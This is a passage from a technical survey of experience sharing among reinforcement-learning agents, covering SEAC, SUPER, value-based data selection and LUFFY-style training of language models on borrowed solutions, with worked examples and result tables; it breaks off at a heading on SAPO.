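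All the hunters faced the same kind of prey, so their totals were at least comparable. Traffic lights face different amounts of traffic, so a count of rewards would make the light at a quiet crossing look expert, and a count of failures would do the same for the light at a congested one, whatever either had learned. Expertness also measures an agent's history rather than the accuracy of its table. When Ahmadabadi and Asadpour filled one hunter's table with random numbers, sharing became less useful, and they left the detection of such agents to future work. Oliveira and Nunes's agents could in principle detect them, because trust in an advisor falls when its advice earns less than it announced.

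## Learning from every agent's experience at once: Shared Experience Actor-Critic

In *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020) train agents that all start as beginners and learn at the same time in the same environment. Each agent learns from every step that any of them takes, using importance weights to correct for the differences between their policies. Unlike Oliveira and Nunes's agents, these agents don't have to decide when to ask for advice or whom to trust.

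### Why another agent's data biases an actor-critic agent

An actor-critic agent trains two neural networks. The actor is its policy, which gives each action a probability. The critic estimates the value of the current state if the agent keeps following that policy. After each step, the agent computes the temporal-difference error, r + γV(s′) − V(s). If the error is positive, the action turned out better than the critic predicted, and the agent makes it more likely; if the error is negative, the agent makes it less likely. The critic also moves its estimate towards r + γV(s′).

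This method is on-policy, so it needs each action to appear in the data as often as the agent's own policy would choose it. Suppose an episode ends with a choice between two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. If the receiving agent takes the good action with probability 0.1, the state is worth 0.1 to it. If the source agent takes the good action with probability 0.5, a critic trained on the source's data would estimate the state's value at 0.5, which is five times too high for the receiver.

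The importance weight is the receiver's probability of taking the action divided by the source's. For the good action it is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and for the bad one 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If the source visits the state 100 times, its 50 good choices count as 10 and its 50 bad ones as 90, the same split the receiver would have produced itself. The critic then learns the correct value of 0.1.

### The loss, term by term

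The agents may see only part of the state, so their networks work from an observation o. Let i be the agent that is learning and k the agent that took the step. Agent i adjusts its actor to reduce

$$-\,\delta_i \log \pi_i(a_i|o_i)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{k\neq i}\frac{\pi_i(a_k|o_k)}{\pi_k(a_k|o_k)}\,\delta_k \log \pi_i(a_k|o_k), \qquad \delta_k = r_k + \gamma V_i(o'_k) - V_i(o_k).$$

The first term is ordinary actor-critic learning from the agent's own step. The sum adds the same term for every other agent's step, multiplied by the importance weight. A borrowed step with an error of 2 and a weight of 0.2 changes the policy as much as one of the agent's own steps with an error of 0.4. The other agent supplies the observations, action and reward, but the learning agent's own critic supplies the values. The critic's loss likewise adds the weighted squared errors on the other agents' steps to the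 squared error on the agent's own step.

The factor λ sets how much the others' experience counts overall. When λ is 0, the agents learn independently. Christianos and colleagues set it to 1 and found similar results over a wide range of values.

Weighting can also mean that an agent learns almost nothing from good experience. If an expert takes an action with probability 0.9 and a novice would take it with probability 0.001, the novice gives that step a weight of about 0.001. The method therefore works better for peers that improve together than for a novice training alongside an expert. Lin's filter on taught lessons had a similar drawback.

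The weight corrects for the choice of one action, but not for the earlier choices that brought the source to that state. *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (2025) corrects for all the choices in an episode by multiplying its return by the ratio of the two agents' probabilities of producing that episode. In a fixed environment, that ratio is the product of the weights at every step. Over 25 steps, weights of 1.5 multiply to about 25,000 and weights of 0.5 to about 0.00000003, so a few episodes would dominate training. Weighting single actions leaves some bias but avoids these extremes.

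### Four worlds with rare rewards

Christianos and colleagues tested the method, known as SEAC, in four simulated environments:

- In a hunting game, three predators chase a trained prey. They are rewarded only when at least two of them are next to it.
- In a battle from the video game *StarCraft*, three marines fight three others and receive 1 for a win or −1 for a defeat.
- In level-based foraging, agents and food items have levels. Agents can collect an item only if their levels add up to at least the item's level.
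- In a simulated warehouse, robots that see only a 3-by-3 patch of cells earn 1 for each requested shelf they deliver. They must then find an empty place for the shelf before they can fetch another.

One baseline was a set of independent actor-critic agents. Another was a single policy that all the agents used and trained, the deep-learning counterpart of Tan's common policy. The other three were established methods. MADDPG gives each agent a critic that sees what all the agents observe and do, QMIX combines the agents' Q-values into a value for the whole team, and ROMA encourages the agents to develop roles. The table gives average results after training, over five runs:

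| Task | Independent | One shared policy | SEAC | Best established method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | −0.04 | −0.04 | 1.93 | 2.04 (MADDPG) |
| *StarCraft* | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.03 | 0.00 (QMIX and ROMA) |
| Foraging, large grid | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.03 (QMIX and ROMA) |
| Foraging, joint collection | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.79 (QMIX) |
| Warehouse, 10 × 11 | 40.10 | 36.79 | 45.11 | 0.01 (ROMA) |
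| Warehouse, 10 × 20 | 13.75 | 9.53 | 23.96 | 0.00 (all three) |

SEAC needed up to 70% fewer training steps than the baselines. In the warehouse, it began to improve after roughly 1/N as many steps as the independent agents did, where N is the number of agents. Sharing added less than 3% to the running time on average, and between 0.4% and 3.9% on individual tasks, because the simulation often took more time than the learning.

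SEAC's advantage over independent agents was largest where rewards were rare. The difference was not significant on the easiest foraging task. In *StarCraft*, no method learned to win, and a score near zero meant the SEAC agents had learned to run away.

The comparison with established methods is weaker evidence. MADDPG matched SEAC at hunting, and QMIX did about as well when the foragers had to collect food jointly. QMIX and ROMA require a common reward, so in the other tasks they learned from the sum of all the agents' rewards. One reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), which published the work, voted against acceptance because the baselines seemed weak, and pointed out that QMIX and MADDPG could also have exploited the agents' similarity. QMIX's zero scores in the warehouse may also depend on its settings and training time. In *MARL Warehouse Robots* (2025), QMIX learned nothing in 2 million steps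 with default settings, but reached 3.25 with two robots after 20 to 30 million steps.

### Separate policies or one

SEAC and the single shared policy both learned from all the agents' data, so the amount of data can't explain why SEAC did better. Christianos and colleagues suggest that SEAC combines the advantages of the other two arrangements.

Independent agents learn at different speeds, and the first to succeed can hold back the rest. A warehouse robot that learns early delivers all the requested shelves, leaving the others nothing to earn rewards for. A forager whose partners still wander aimlessly settles for food it can collect alone. A marine that fights without its team's help loses, and wrongly learns that fighting is useless. Sharing experience keeps the agents at a similar level, so they get more chances to practise together.

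A single policy shared by all the agents also keeps them equally skilled, and at first it learns about as fast as SEAC. But it then stops improving, because agents with identical policies find it harder to divide up the work. SEAC agents' policies can diverge, because each agent starts with different random network weights and has its own incentive to vary its actions.

The measured weights support this account. Most stayed between 0.5 and 1.5, so the policies were similar but not identical. Their centring on 1 is not evidence, because importance weights average 1 whenever the source has some chance of taking every action the receiver might take. Another NeurIPS reviewer had expected the weights to fall almost to zero, since agents in a team usually need different policies. The reviewer accepted the narrow range as an answer but added that the method can then produce only similar policies.

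Christianos and colleagues offer their explanation as a conjecture, and later comparisons give it mixed support. In *Efficient Exploration in Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Schäfer (2024) tested nine algorithms on 25 cooperative tasks, with both shared and separate networks. Shared networks did better on average in every group of tasks except simple matrix games, and the gain tended to be larger where rewards were rarer. In the 10 × 20 warehouse, independent actor-critic learning scored 6.54 with a shared policy and 3.10 with separate ones, reversing the 2020 ranking. This may be because Schäfer's robots all received the same team reward, so an early learner could not take the others' rewards.

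However, Schäfer's separate networks did not share data, so agents gained the freedom to act differently but lost access to each other's experience. His results suggest that this access usually matters more than the freedom, which is compatible with SEAC's success. They also show how much a better learning rule can improve a single policy. With shared networks, a method called MAPPO scored 49.4 and 27.0 on the two warehouse tasks, slightly above SEAC's 45.1 and 24.0, although the figures come from separate experiments.

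A shared network can also treat agents differently if its input includes the agent's number. In *Unreal-MAP* (2025), the shared networks received this number, and actor-critic methods that used them outperformed those with separate networks.

The case for separate policies gets stronger as the agents' jobs become more different. In *CocoRNA* (2026), several agents each design part of an RNA molecule, and separate policies did slightly better than a shared one. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studied a related problem, in which one policy has to behave differently in successive phases of a task. The single policy performed worse as the number of distinct phases grew, while a set of specialised policies did not. A larger network didn't help, so the problem was in training the policy rather than in its capacity.

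*Prism* (Kim, Oh and Kim, 2026) is a compromise in which agents share the directions along which each layer of their networks transforms its input, but each agent learns separately how strongly to use each direction. This gave competitive results on level-based foraging and other tasks with less computation.

### What the agents must have in common

SEAC requires all agents to have the same kinds of observations and the same set of actions. The receiver also needs the probability the source assigned to each action it took. A partner can send this as one extra number per step, but an agent that only watches, like Whitehead's or Price and Boutilier's, cannot observe it.

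The agents' roles must also be interchangeable. To derive the loss for two agents, Christianos and colleagues assume that if the agents swapped places and actions, they would also swap rewards. Their goals can differ in detail, as when two foragers each want the food for themselves, but what works for one must work for the other in the same position. The weight doesn't correct for cases where this assumption fails. If one robot can pass through a door that is locked for the other, both may choose to go forward with probability 0.5, and the misleading step gets a full weight of 1.

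The derivation also assumes that an agent's reward depends only on its own action. This is not strictly true when two predators must close in together or two foragers must lift the same item, so the loss is an approximation in some of the tasks where it helped most.

Q-learning doesn't need the action probabilities, so Christianos and colleagues also let deep Q-learning agents draw from each other's replay buffers. This helped less consistently, significantly raising the score on a foraging task but only making results vary less between runs in the warehouse. One likely reason is that each Q-learning agent trained on the same number of transitions with or without sharing, whereas each SEAC agent trained on N times as many as an independent agent.

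### Later methods

Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Off-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2024), let an agent learn only from others whose policies are close to its own. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence and exclude any agent whose divergence exceeds a set threshold. In a small maze, agents learned faster with a threshold of 0.1 than with 0.01, which left each agent with only its own experience. Thresholds of 1 and 10 let in experience that pulled the policy in conflicting directions.

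A second maze shows why it matters whose experience an agent learns from. Red and black agents were barred from different cells, so their best routes conflicted, while a blue agent's best route was close to the black agent's. The red and black agents got stuck on a poor solution when they shared experience, but the black and blue agents still found the best one.

Chen and colleagues also compared their method with SEAC in simulated football. In the two simplest exercises, all the methods scored about 90 or more. The counterattacks were harder:

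| Whose experience each agent uses | Easier counterattack | Harder counterattack |
|---|---|---|
| Its own only (HAPPO) | 25.8 | 13.5 |
| Everyone's, with separate policies (SEAC) | 52.1 | 36.4 |
| Everyone's, with one policy (MAPPO) | 59.7 | 58.5 |
| That of similar agents (OATRPO) | 94.9 | 89.1 |

SEAC again did better than learning alone, but the single policy overtook it, and selective sharing did far better than both. The methods use different learning rules, so selection may not explain the whole gap. A designer has to set the threshold by hand, and Chen and colleagues leave automatic adjustment to future work.

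Malucelli and colleagues (2025) instead have agents exchange experience only with their neighbours. They present this as a compromise between central training and fully separate learning. *Comparative Study of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Algorithms in Parameterized Action Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the basic arrangement of separate networks and common data, in which independent actor-critic agents all learn from one replay buffer.

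Importance weights between agents are now also used with language models, where they must be limited more because the models can differ greatly. *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the plain importance ratio as too aggressive, even when adjusted for response length. Its method gives less weight to responses that the model learning from them would be unlikely to write.

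Papers on new methods no longer always compare them with SEAC. *LLM-ALSO* (2026), for example, still uses level-based foraging to test learning from rare rewards, but does not include SEAC among its baselines.

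## Choosing which transitions to pass on

In a group of eight SEAC agents, each receives seven transitions for every one of its own. Many of these add little to what it has already learned. In *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren (2024) present SUPER, a method in which each agent sends only the few transitions whose results it predicted worst. They found that sharing this small selection worked better than sharing everything.

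### Sending the largest surprises

Each SUPER agent is a deep Q-learner with its own network and replay buffer. Training repeats three steps:

1. Every agent acts for a few steps and stores the transitions in its own buffer.
2. Every agent sends the transitions with the largest temporal-difference errors to all the others, which put them straight into their buffers.
3. Every agent draws a batch from its own buffer and learns from it.

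A result counts as surprising if it was much better or much worse than predicted. The idea of choosing transitions by surprise comes from prioritized experience replay, in which a single agent replays its most surprising transitions most often.

The designer sets a bandwidth β, the fraction of transitions that each agent should send. To decide whether a new error is large, the agent compares it with its last 1,500 errors. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tried three rules for this. Suppose that β is 0.2 and that the agent has only five errors to compare:

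| Error | Quantile rule | Gaussian rule | Stochastic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Keep | Keep | Send with probability 2% |
| 0.2 | Keep | Keep | Send with probability 4% |
| 0.3 | Keep | Keep | Send with probability 6% |
| 2.0 | Keep | Send | Send with probability 40% |
| 2.4 | Send | Send | Send with probability 48% |

Under the quantile rule, the agent sends the 20% of transitions with the largest errors, which here is one transition. The Gaussian rule assumes the errors follow a normal distribution. Their mean is 1.0 and their standard deviation is 0.99. A normal variable is more than 0.84 standard deviations above its mean 20% of the time, so the agent sends any transition with an error above 1.0 + 0.84 × 0.99 = 1.83. This includes both transitions with large errors, whereas the quantile rule includes only one of them. Under the stochastic rule, the agent sends each transition with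 a probability proportional to its error.

The published formulas for the last two rules seem to contain mistakes. The Gaussian formula multiplies 0.84 by the variance instead of the standard deviation, which makes little difference here but would change the selection if all rewards were ten times larger. The stochastic formula leaves out the number of errors being compared, and without it every probability in the table would be a fifth as large.

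The quantile and Gaussian rules performed about equally well, and the stochastic rule did the same or worse. One explanation from Gerstgrasser and colleagues is that an agent considers each transition for sending only once. If the random draw skips an important transition, the other agents never receive it.

### Results in shared worlds

In the main test, Pursuit, eight agents chase 30 randomly moving evaders around a 16-by-16 grid. Two or more agents have to surround an evader to capture it, and each of them then earns 5 points. In Battle, two teams of six fight each other. In Adversarial-Pursuit, eight prey flee from four predators and lose a point whenever a predator tags them. The fighters on one team and the prey shared experience, while their opponents followed policies that they had learned beforehand. The table gives total rewards with the quantile rule and a bandwidth of 0.1:

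| Game | Training steps | No sharing | SUPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | 800,000 | 181.4 | 454.5 |
| Battle | 150,000 | −19.0 | 5.5 |
| Battle | 300,000 | 9.5 | 17.1 |
| Adversarial-Pursuit | 300,000 | −719.8 | −506.3 |

SUPER also beat independent learning in three other multi-agent games and in two-player *Space Invaders*. A single policy for all the agents did much worse than SUPER in Pursuit, about as well in Battle, and better in Adversarial-Pursuit.

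SEAC did worse in Pursuit than Q-learners that shared nothing, and took about ten times as long as SUPER to reach the same level. This is weak evidence about selection, because SEAC uses a different learning rule. A fairer test keeps the Q-learners and changes only which transitions they send. Agents that sent every transition, or a small random fraction, did not do significantly better in Pursuit or Battle than agents that sent none. After one to two million steps of Pursuit, sharing everything was slightly worse than not sharing, and the best bandwidths were between 1% and 10%. The results in Adversarial-Pursuit depended more on when the researchers measured them.

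### Why a small share can be better than everything

Part of the explanation may be how much of the data in each agent's buffer comes from its own experience. If an agent has seven partners that each send a fraction β of their transitions, it produces 1/(1 + 7β) of the data in its buffer. That is 59% when β = 0.1, but only 12.5% when the partners send everything, which may be too little for the agent to correct its own mistakes, as with the Atari agents that pooled all their data.

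Which transitions the agents send must matter too, since a small random selection leaves the agent with just as much of its own data and didn't help either. Suppose that one transition in a thousand is a capture. A random tenth of the transitions contains only about a tenth of the captures, while a filter for large errors passes on nearly all of them as long as captures are still unexpected. The receiver then replays them often, because it also uses prioritized replay.

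The filter uses the sender's error, which may differ from the receiver's. In the delivery-robot example, the step down the corridor had an error of 6 for the receiving robot. A sending robot that had already learned the corridor would have had an error near zero and not shared the transition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe the sender's error as a heuristic and don't expect it to work when agents are very different. They suggest using the receiver's error instead, but the sender would then need to know, or learn to predict, how the receiver's values are changing.

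Selecting by surprise can also make a risky action look better than it is. Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, so its correct value is 1. An agent that has learned this value has an error of 9 when it wins and 1 when it loses, so a filter with a threshold between the two sends only the wins. If eight agents each try the action 100 times with average luck, each agent's buffer holds its own 10 wins and 90 losses, plus 70 wins from the others. The average reward in the buffer is then 4.7, almost five times the correct value. SUPER doesn't correct for this bias, but it did well in Pursuit even though the evaders moved at random, so the bias can't have been serious there.

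### Letting the receiver choose

A receiver has better information than a sender about which transitions it lacks, so it can request them. *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Souza, Ramos and Ralha, 2019) calls its version of this focused sharing. The states are divided into cells, and after each episode an agent posts a list of the cell-action combinations for which it has ten or fewer transitions. Its partner then sends up to 128 transitions, chosen at random from those that match the list.

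Two agents learned to balance a pole on a cart, each in its own copy of the task. Souza and colleagues compared focused sharing with sending random transitions, sending those with large errors, and combining the last method with the list:

| Method | Average episodes to learn the task | Failed runs out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 318 | 0 |
| Two agents, random transitions | 318 | 0 |
| Two agents, focused sharing | 154 | 0 |
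| One agent with prioritized replay | 300 | 0 |
| The same with a partner, large errors | 460 | 26 |
| The same with a partner, large errors from the list | 207 | 5 |

With focused sharing, two agents learned the task in 154 episodes each, about half the 318 that one agent needed, so the total experience required was almost the same. The median number of episodes fell from 254 with one agent to 111 with two and 99 with four, but rose to 123 with ten.

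Choosing by surprise alone did harm here, although it was essential to SUPER. Souza and colleagues suspect that new transitions kept arriving with top priority, so the agent discarded older ones before replaying them. The amount of sharing probably contributed. A SUPER agent offers each transition once and sends perhaps a tenth of them. These agents sent up to 128 transitions after every episode, even when the pole had fallen within a few steps, and could send the same transition again later. The list reduces the number sent, because a receiver stops asking for transitions from a cell once it has enough of them. However, dividing states into cells is practical for the four numbers that describe a cart and a pole, not for images.

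*Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* replaces the cells with a learned measure of familiarity. Each agent has a fixed network with random weights and trains a second network to predict the first one's output for its own transitions. The prediction error is larger for unfamiliar transitions, so it serves as a measure of uncertainty. Both networks take the whole transition as input, so an untried action in a familiar state still counts as unfamiliar.

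At regular intervals, the agents choose one agent as the source for the others. The source can be the agent that has recently earned the most reward, or the one with the lowest average uncertainty about its stored transitions. Each receiver then subtracts the source's uncertainty about each transition from its own, and learns from the transitions with the largest differences. If the source's uncertainty is 0.1 and the receiver's is 0.7, the difference is 0.6. If both are equally uncertain about a transition, the difference is zero, even if that uncertainty is high.

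Choosing the source by reward was no better than choosing it by uncertainty. The two worked about equally well on the pole-balancing task, and uncertainty was slightly better in a contest between two teams of predators. The main experiments therefore used the agent with the lowest uncertainty, which gave mixed results:

- With five agents balancing poles, sharing brought a small improvement late in training.
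- In the predator contest, sharing improved the average reward, the number of prey caught and the chance of winning.
- In simulated football with three attackers against two defenders, the attackers scored up to 2.5 times as often as attackers that learned independently. They accepted only 100 transitions each time, once every 400 episodes. Attackers with advice from trained experts learned much faster, but their lead had shrunk greatly by the end.
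- In a simulated fleet of 200 shared taxis, where each of four agents controlled the cars in one part of Manhattan, sharing slightly reduced the number of requests served and increased the distance that cars drove empty.

The taxi result suggests that unfamiliarity can be a poor measure of which transitions are worth sharing. An agent will find another district's transitions unfamiliar, so the filter favours them whether or not they are useful in its own district. But unfamiliar data did not always hurt. When all the agents learned in the same area but some trained on morning demand and others on evening demand, sharing increased the number of requests served in the evening.

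Accepting more transitions at a time did not reliably improve performance either. Accepting 5,000 worked best for pole balancing, but in the predator contest it generally did worse than accepting fewer. Having the receiver filter transitions also saves less communication than SUPER does, because the agents exchange whole buffers of 10,000 transitions or more before the receivers discard most of them.

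### Discounting what the receiver would not do

*Safe and Robust Experience Sharing for Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Saglam, Cicek and colleagues, 2022) lets the receiver use every transition but gives less weight to those from agents that act differently from the receiver. The agents control simulated robots with continuous actions, such as the force at each joint. Their policies return one exact action for each state instead of a set of probabilities, so the agents can't calculate the importance weights that SEAC uses.

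Instead, the receiver looks at the states in a batch of borrowed transitions, works out what it would have done in each, and subtracts its action from the source's. If the policies are alike, these differences should look like the small random noise that the agents add to their actions in order to explore. The receiver measures how far they depart from such noise with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions. A divergence of ρ gives all the borrowed transitions in the batch a weight of

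$$\lambda = e^{-\rho}.$$

A divergence of 0 gives full weight, and a divergence of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.61. Saglam and colleagues say that the weight approaches 0 for very different policies. But with the usual definition, the divergence can't exceed the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, so the weight can't fall below 0.5. They may have used a variant without this limit.

Even so, the correction had a large effect. With a buffer of 100,000 transitions, two agents that shared experience using the correction averaged 5,123 with a four-legged robot, compared with 818 without it. In a lunar landing task, the scores were 284 and −8. Pairs that used the correction also did better than a single agent in every task, although each pair collected twice as much experience.

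Saglam and colleagues discount transitions in which the source did something the receiver would not have done, while SUPER selects transitions whose results an agent failed to predict. The two criteria are compatible, because a transition can meet both if the source did what the receiver would have done and the result was unexpected.

### Choosing by value: Conservative Data Sharing

Unlike the agents discussed so far, a learner that has only a fixed set of recorded data can't practise, so it can't check whether a borrowed transition has misled it. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) studied such learners in *Conservative Data Sharing for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using data from several tasks in the same world. For example, a robot learning to jump can use a record of running if it recomputes the rewards for jumping.

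Sharing everything in this way can do harm even though each transition is valid. Because the learner can't practise, it has to stay close to the behaviour in its data, and adding data from other tasks changes that behaviour. In one test, a simulated two-legged robot had 5,000 expert transitions for jumping and about 28 times as many from running, most of it mediocre. Its jumping score fell from 1,575 with the jumping data alone to 885 with all the data.

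The remedy is to admit a transition only if the receiving task gives it a high enough expected value. Let D be the task's own data and Q̂ its conservative Q-value, which includes a penalty for actions that the data don't support. The learner admits the step (s, a) if

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) \;\geq\; P_{k\%}\left\{\hat{Q}(s',a') : (s',a') \in D\right\},$$

where the right-hand side is the value that the top k% of the task's own transitions reach. If the values of those transitions are 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 and k is 40, the threshold is 7. A borrowed step worth 8 gets in, and one worth 6 doesn't. The learner repeats the selection as its values change.

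| Data used | Jumping | Average of three walking-robot tasks | Doors and drawers | Picking and placing objects, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own | 1,575 | 927 | 33.4% | 60.8% |
| Everything | 885 | 781 | 59.4% | 66.4% |
| Selected by value | 1,418 | 1,014 | 70.1% | 74.8% |

Selection recovered most of the loss in jumping and did best on average in all three settings. But sharing everything also helped when all three walking-robot datasets were of medium quality, raising the average from 285 to 748. Yu and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, which admitted a transition only if it didn't move the data further from the policy being learned. This rule was too restrictive, with a success rate of 49.3% on the doors and drawers and zero in three of four maze tests.

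Selecting by value and selecting by surprise can lead to opposite choices. Suppose an agent expects a step to be worth 2 but falls into a pit worth −10. On another step, it expects a value of 8 and gets 8. The fall has an error of 12 and the good step has an error of 0, so SUPER sends the fall. Conservative Data Sharing selects by value, so it accepts the good step and rejects the fall.

Each choice suits its learner. A SUPER agent still has to explore, so seeing another agent's mistake can help it avoid the same one. A learner with fixed data needs examples of good actions more than examples of bad ones, because the penalty already steers it away from actions that its data don't support. Price and Boutilier's observer also chose by expected value minus a penalty for uncertainty, but it was choosing whose behaviour to rely on in each state, while the fixed-data learner chooses which transitions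 to train on.

The method works only if every task has the same dynamics and the learner can compute its own reward for any step. Both conditions are easy to meet when one robot collects all the data, but harder when several agents act in the same world.

### When shared experience goes out of date

As in Tan's joint hunts, an old transition can mislead an agent once its partner has improved. Suppose a pursuer moves to one side of an evader, and a capture, worth 5 points, requires its partner to close in from the other side. The partner does so 10% of the time early in training and 80% of the time later. The move is now worth 4 points on average, but averaging over a buffer with equal numbers of old and new transitions gives 2.25. Adding more old data would reduce the noise in this estimate but would not correct its bias.

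This happens to an agent's own transitions as well as borrowed ones. A borrowed transition may also depend on how the receiver itself behaved before it improved, because the receiver was one of the other agents in the sender's environment.

Prioritized replay can make the problem worse. Once the pursuer correctly values the move at 4, an outdated transition in which the partner failed to help has a large error, so the agent will replay it more often. Large errors can also help. When a partner's behaviour has just changed, new transitions have large errors, so a filter like SUPER's will tend to send them.

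Sharing also replaces old data faster. In Pursuit, each buffer held 120,000 transitions, which covers the last 120,000 steps for an agent that stores only its own. If seven partners each send a tenth of their transitions, the buffer covers about the last 71,000 steps, and if they send everything, it covers the last 15,000. The agents that shared everything had the freshest data and still did badly, so stale data is unlikely to be the reason.

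The other methods offer less evidence. Souza and colleagues, like Saglam and colleagues, ran their agents in separate copies of the world, where one agent's progress can't change the results of another's actions. The weight for similar policies would not detect the problem anyway, because it compares only the sender's actions with the receiver's, and a third agent may have changed. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested SUPER in worlds where every agent kept learning, including versions of Battle and Adversarial-Pursuit in which the opponents learned too, and sharing still helped. However, they did not separate the effect of old transitions from that of new ones.

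Mobile phone networks are a practical case of agents that affect each other's results. *Selective Experience Sharing in Reinforcement Learning Enhances Interference Management* (Dahal and Vaezi, 2025) simulated two neighbouring base stations with three users each. Each station was a deep Q-learner that adjusted the power and direction of its signals, which could interfere with reception in the other cell. A station sent its neighbour a transition only when interference from outside its cell rose above roughly the level of background noise.

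The stations shared about a quarter of their transitions and achieved 98% of the data rate they reached by sharing everything. Selection reduced communication but, unlike in Pursuit, did not improve the result. One likely reason is that when agents share everything, a station with a single partner still collects half of its training data itself, compared with an eighth for a pursuer.

In Dahal and Vaezi's formulas, a station also receives a penalty of 100 whenever interference exceeds the same threshold. The stations therefore seem to have exchanged only failures, which Conservative Data Sharing would mostly have rejected. These transitions are also the most likely to go out of date, because the neighbour's signal caused the interference. Each transition includes the action of the station that suffered the interference but not the neighbour's action, so the penalty can stay in a buffer after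 the neighbour has turned its signal elsewhere.

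## Language models trained on other models' attempts

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement-learning terms, the state is the text so far, including the question, and the action is the next token. The next state is the text with that token added. If the question has a known answer, a program checks the finished attempt and gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each attempt is therefore an episode with a single reward at the end.

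Language models' episodes are easy to share. Adding a word to a text has the same effect whichever model adds it, any model can read the result, and the checker rewards all models alike. Models from different developers split text into different tokens, but a learner can re-split a borrowed text into its own tokens. Learning from the episodes is harder, because the usual training methods are on-policy and a learner may be very unlikely to write what another model wrote.

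One common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several attempts at the same question, and each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_j.$$

Many versions also divide this difference by the standard deviation of the rewards. Training then makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25, before any division by the standard deviation. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, like Whitehead's agents before their first reward. A correct attempt by another model can supply the missing reward, as Lin's taught lessons did.

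### LUFFY: one borrowed solution in every group

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, trained models on about 45,000 maths questions. For each question they had a correct solution by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Their method, LUFFY, repeats these steps:

1. The learner writes seven attempts at a question.
2. DeepSeek-R1's solution joins them as the eighth.
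3. The learner computes all eight advantages from the group's common average.
4. It updates its policy on all eight, with a special weight for the borrowed tokens.

If the learner's seven attempts all fail, the borrowed solution has an advantage of 0.875. If six succeed, the advantage falls to 0.125, and if all seven succeed, it is zero. The learner relies less on the borrowed solution as it improves, whereas Lin phased out his lessons on a fixed schedule.

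The learner would need DeepSeek-R1's probability of writing each borrowed token to compute importance weights. Yan and colleagues set this probability to 1 so that they can use existing solutions without knowing the true value. This is exact only if DeepSeek-R1 would always write the same solution. Each token's weight is then the learner's probability x of writing it. As a result, the learner mostly reinforces what it would have written anyway and neglects unfamiliar steps, which may be the ones it needs.

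Yan and colleagues therefore replace x with x/(x + 0.1). The effect of a borrowed token on the policy depends on the slope of this function. In the gradient, the factor that multiplies the token's log-probability term changes from x to 0.1x/(x + 0.1)²:

| Learner's probability of the token | Factor without reshaping | Factor with reshaping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
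| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Without reshaping, a token with a probability of 0.9 counts 90 times as much as one with a probability of 0.01, but reshaping makes them count about equally.

The main learner was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network). The comparison without sharing used eight of the learner's own attempts per question, so the groups were the same size. These are average scores on six maths tests:

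| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Own attempts only | 45.5 |
| With a borrowed solution, no reshaping | 44.4 |
| With reshaping | 47.8 |
| With reshaping and no limit on policy changes (LUFFY) | 50.1 |

The limit in the last row is GRPO's usual cap on how far one update can move the policy. Yan and colleagues removed it because it blocked some of the larger changes that borrowed solutions required. Adding a borrowed solution alone did not help, and neither reshaping nor removing the limit helped when the learner had only its own attempts. LUFFY's gain therefore depended on combining these changes with borrowed solutions. On three tests outside maths, LUFFY averaged 57.8, only slightly above the 57.3 for training on own attempts only.

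Borrowed solutions helped more when the learner could not succeed alone. On a harder set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B's training reward fell to zero when it learned only from its own attempts, but rose steadily with LUFFY. Yan and colleagues never used more than one borrowed solution per question, so their results don't show how a larger share would affect training.

### Copying first and practising afterwards

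LUFFY also seemed to beat a simpler method, in which the learner first copies DeepSeek-R1's solutions and then practises with reinforcement learning. The simpler method had scored 48.2. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that errors in widely used software had weakened the copying stage. The more serious error made the training program use only the first portion of each batch. LUFFY ran on different software and did not have this problem.

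Limozin and colleagues corrected the errors and repeated the comparison:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LUFFY, as they reproduced it | 46.3 | 14.4 |
| Copying only | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| Copying, then practice | 57.0 | 43.7 |

The Llama scores are averages over five of the six tests. Even LUFFY's original score of 50.1 is lower than the score from copying alone. A short version with 50 practice steps instead of 500 scored 55.6 on the Qwen model and used about 55% as much computation as LUFFY.

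This result suggests that a weak learner should copy another model's solutions before it practises. It does not count against learning from another model, since copying uses the same solutions. After copying, Llama began its practice with about 60% of its attempts correct, so it could learn from most groups of attempts. With LUFFY, fewer than 30% of its attempts were correct even after 500 steps.

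Limozin and colleagues ran LUFFY only once per model and tested only maths. They also note that nobody had tried mixing in another model's solutions after a properly trained copying stage, so LUFFY might still help there.

### SAPO: eight models that exchange attempts

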